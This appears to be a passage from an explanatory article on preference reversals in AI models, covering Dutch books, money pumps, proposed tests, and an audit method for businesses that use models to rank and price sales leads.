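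Random answers create another way to lose money. Suppose a model agrees to pay $5 for the dollar bet in only 20% of calls. A trader who can keep asking will need five attempts on average to make the sale, because the model has no record of its earlier refusals. The trader can repeat the other two offers in the same way. Even a model with a stable preference could lose money through noise alone, so a successful money pump doesn't by itself prove a preference reversal. Limiting how often anyone can repeat an offer would remove much of this risk.

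Researchers have shown that models' inconsistent answers can be exploited in principle. Andrews describes a 2025 study in which Chadwick and colleagues built two kinds of trap. The first, a Dutch book, is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, and trades at those odds, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. It will spend $1.10 and get back $1 whether or not it rains.

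The second trap was a money pump based on circular preferences. A model that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A might pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the option it started with. Exploiting a reversal between choosing and pricing doesn't require circular choices. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the trading cycle on a model's conflicting choices and prices.

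An experimenter could easily test this by offering a model the three trades in separate calls, making each offer only once, and recording how much the model loses. Running the cycle in the opposite direction at the same prices would help separate reversals from noise. A model with a strong standard reversal should rarely complete the opposite cycle, while a model that accepts offers at random should complete both cycles about equally often.

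The experimenter could then repeat the test with a record of past trades in the prompt, and again with an explanation of the money pump instead of the record. Loomes and colleagues describe experiments by Cherry and Shogren in which hypothetical examples of money pumps were enough to change people's later answers, so an explanation might also change a model's answers. A further version could show the model the results of earlier bets, to test whether they affect it as they affect people.

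### Losses without an adversary

A wrong price can also cost money without any cycle. Suppose a bet is worth $4 to its owner, but she asks for $6, and a random counteroffer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10. The offer has a 20% chance of falling between $4 and $6, and she then misses an average gain of $1, so her mistake costs 20 cents on average. Asking for $8 would cost her 80 cents on average, because a larger error makes a missed sale both more likely and more expensive.

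The amounts at stake in the human experiments were often tiny. Braga reports that the economist Glenn Harrison estimated the average cost of inconsistency in one experiment at about 12 cents when a decision counted, and less than a cent after allowing for the 1 in 18 chance of a decision counting. Harrison argued that participants therefore had little reason to be careful. Braga objects that the true cost could be several times higher, because the calculation probably gives only the smallest loss consistent with people's answers.

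For a business, the more common problem is a system that recommends options by comparing them but ranks them by stated value. The 2026 experimenter gives the example of a small company that uses a model to sort its sales leads. Lead A has an 80% chance of producing a $300 job, and lead B has a 20% chance of producing a $1,400 job. The model recommends calling lead A first, but in a separate session it recommends a higher asking price for lead B. The experimenter describes the leads as equal in expected value, but lead A is worth $240 on average and lead B $280.

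Suppose the model values lead A at $230 and lead B at $350 but recommends calling A first. A company that buys leads at those prices and follows the recommendation will pay more for the lead it calls second. If it discards every lead valued below $250, it will throw away A, the lead the model recommends calling first. If it has time to call only one lead in each pair and wants the most revenue, following the recommendation will cost it $40 per pair on average, or $4,000 over a hundred pairs.

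A company that needs a job this week may be right to call lead A, as recommended, rather than follow the stated values. Its owner has to decide what the system should aim for before anyone can say which answer to correct.

The experimenter advises companies to test all the formats they use together, including recommendations, scores, prices, bids, rankings and thresholds. Building on the scoring method above, an audit could go like this:

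1. Collect pairs of options from the company's real work, mostly pairs in which one option has the better chance and the other has the larger payoff. Add a few in which one option is better on both.
2. Ask for a recommendation and for separate values in different calls, with the same prompts and reasoning setting that the company normally uses. Repeat each question about 30 times, and reverse the order of the options in half of the comparisons.
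3. For each pair, calculate how often the model recommends the safer option and how often it values that option more highly. Flag the pairs in which one figure is clearly above one half and the other clearly below it, and count ties separately.
4. Estimate what each conflict would cost, using the company's own goal.

The experimenter also warns against relying only on the highest reasoning setting, since many reversals remained there. A more dependable solution is to base every decision about a lead on the same number. The model could estimate the lead's chance of success and the size of the job, and ordinary software could multiply the two and use the result both to order the calls and to set the prices. The calls and the prices could then no longer rank the leads differently. The estimates could still be wrong, so the company should check them against how many leads turn into jobs and how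 much those jobs pay.
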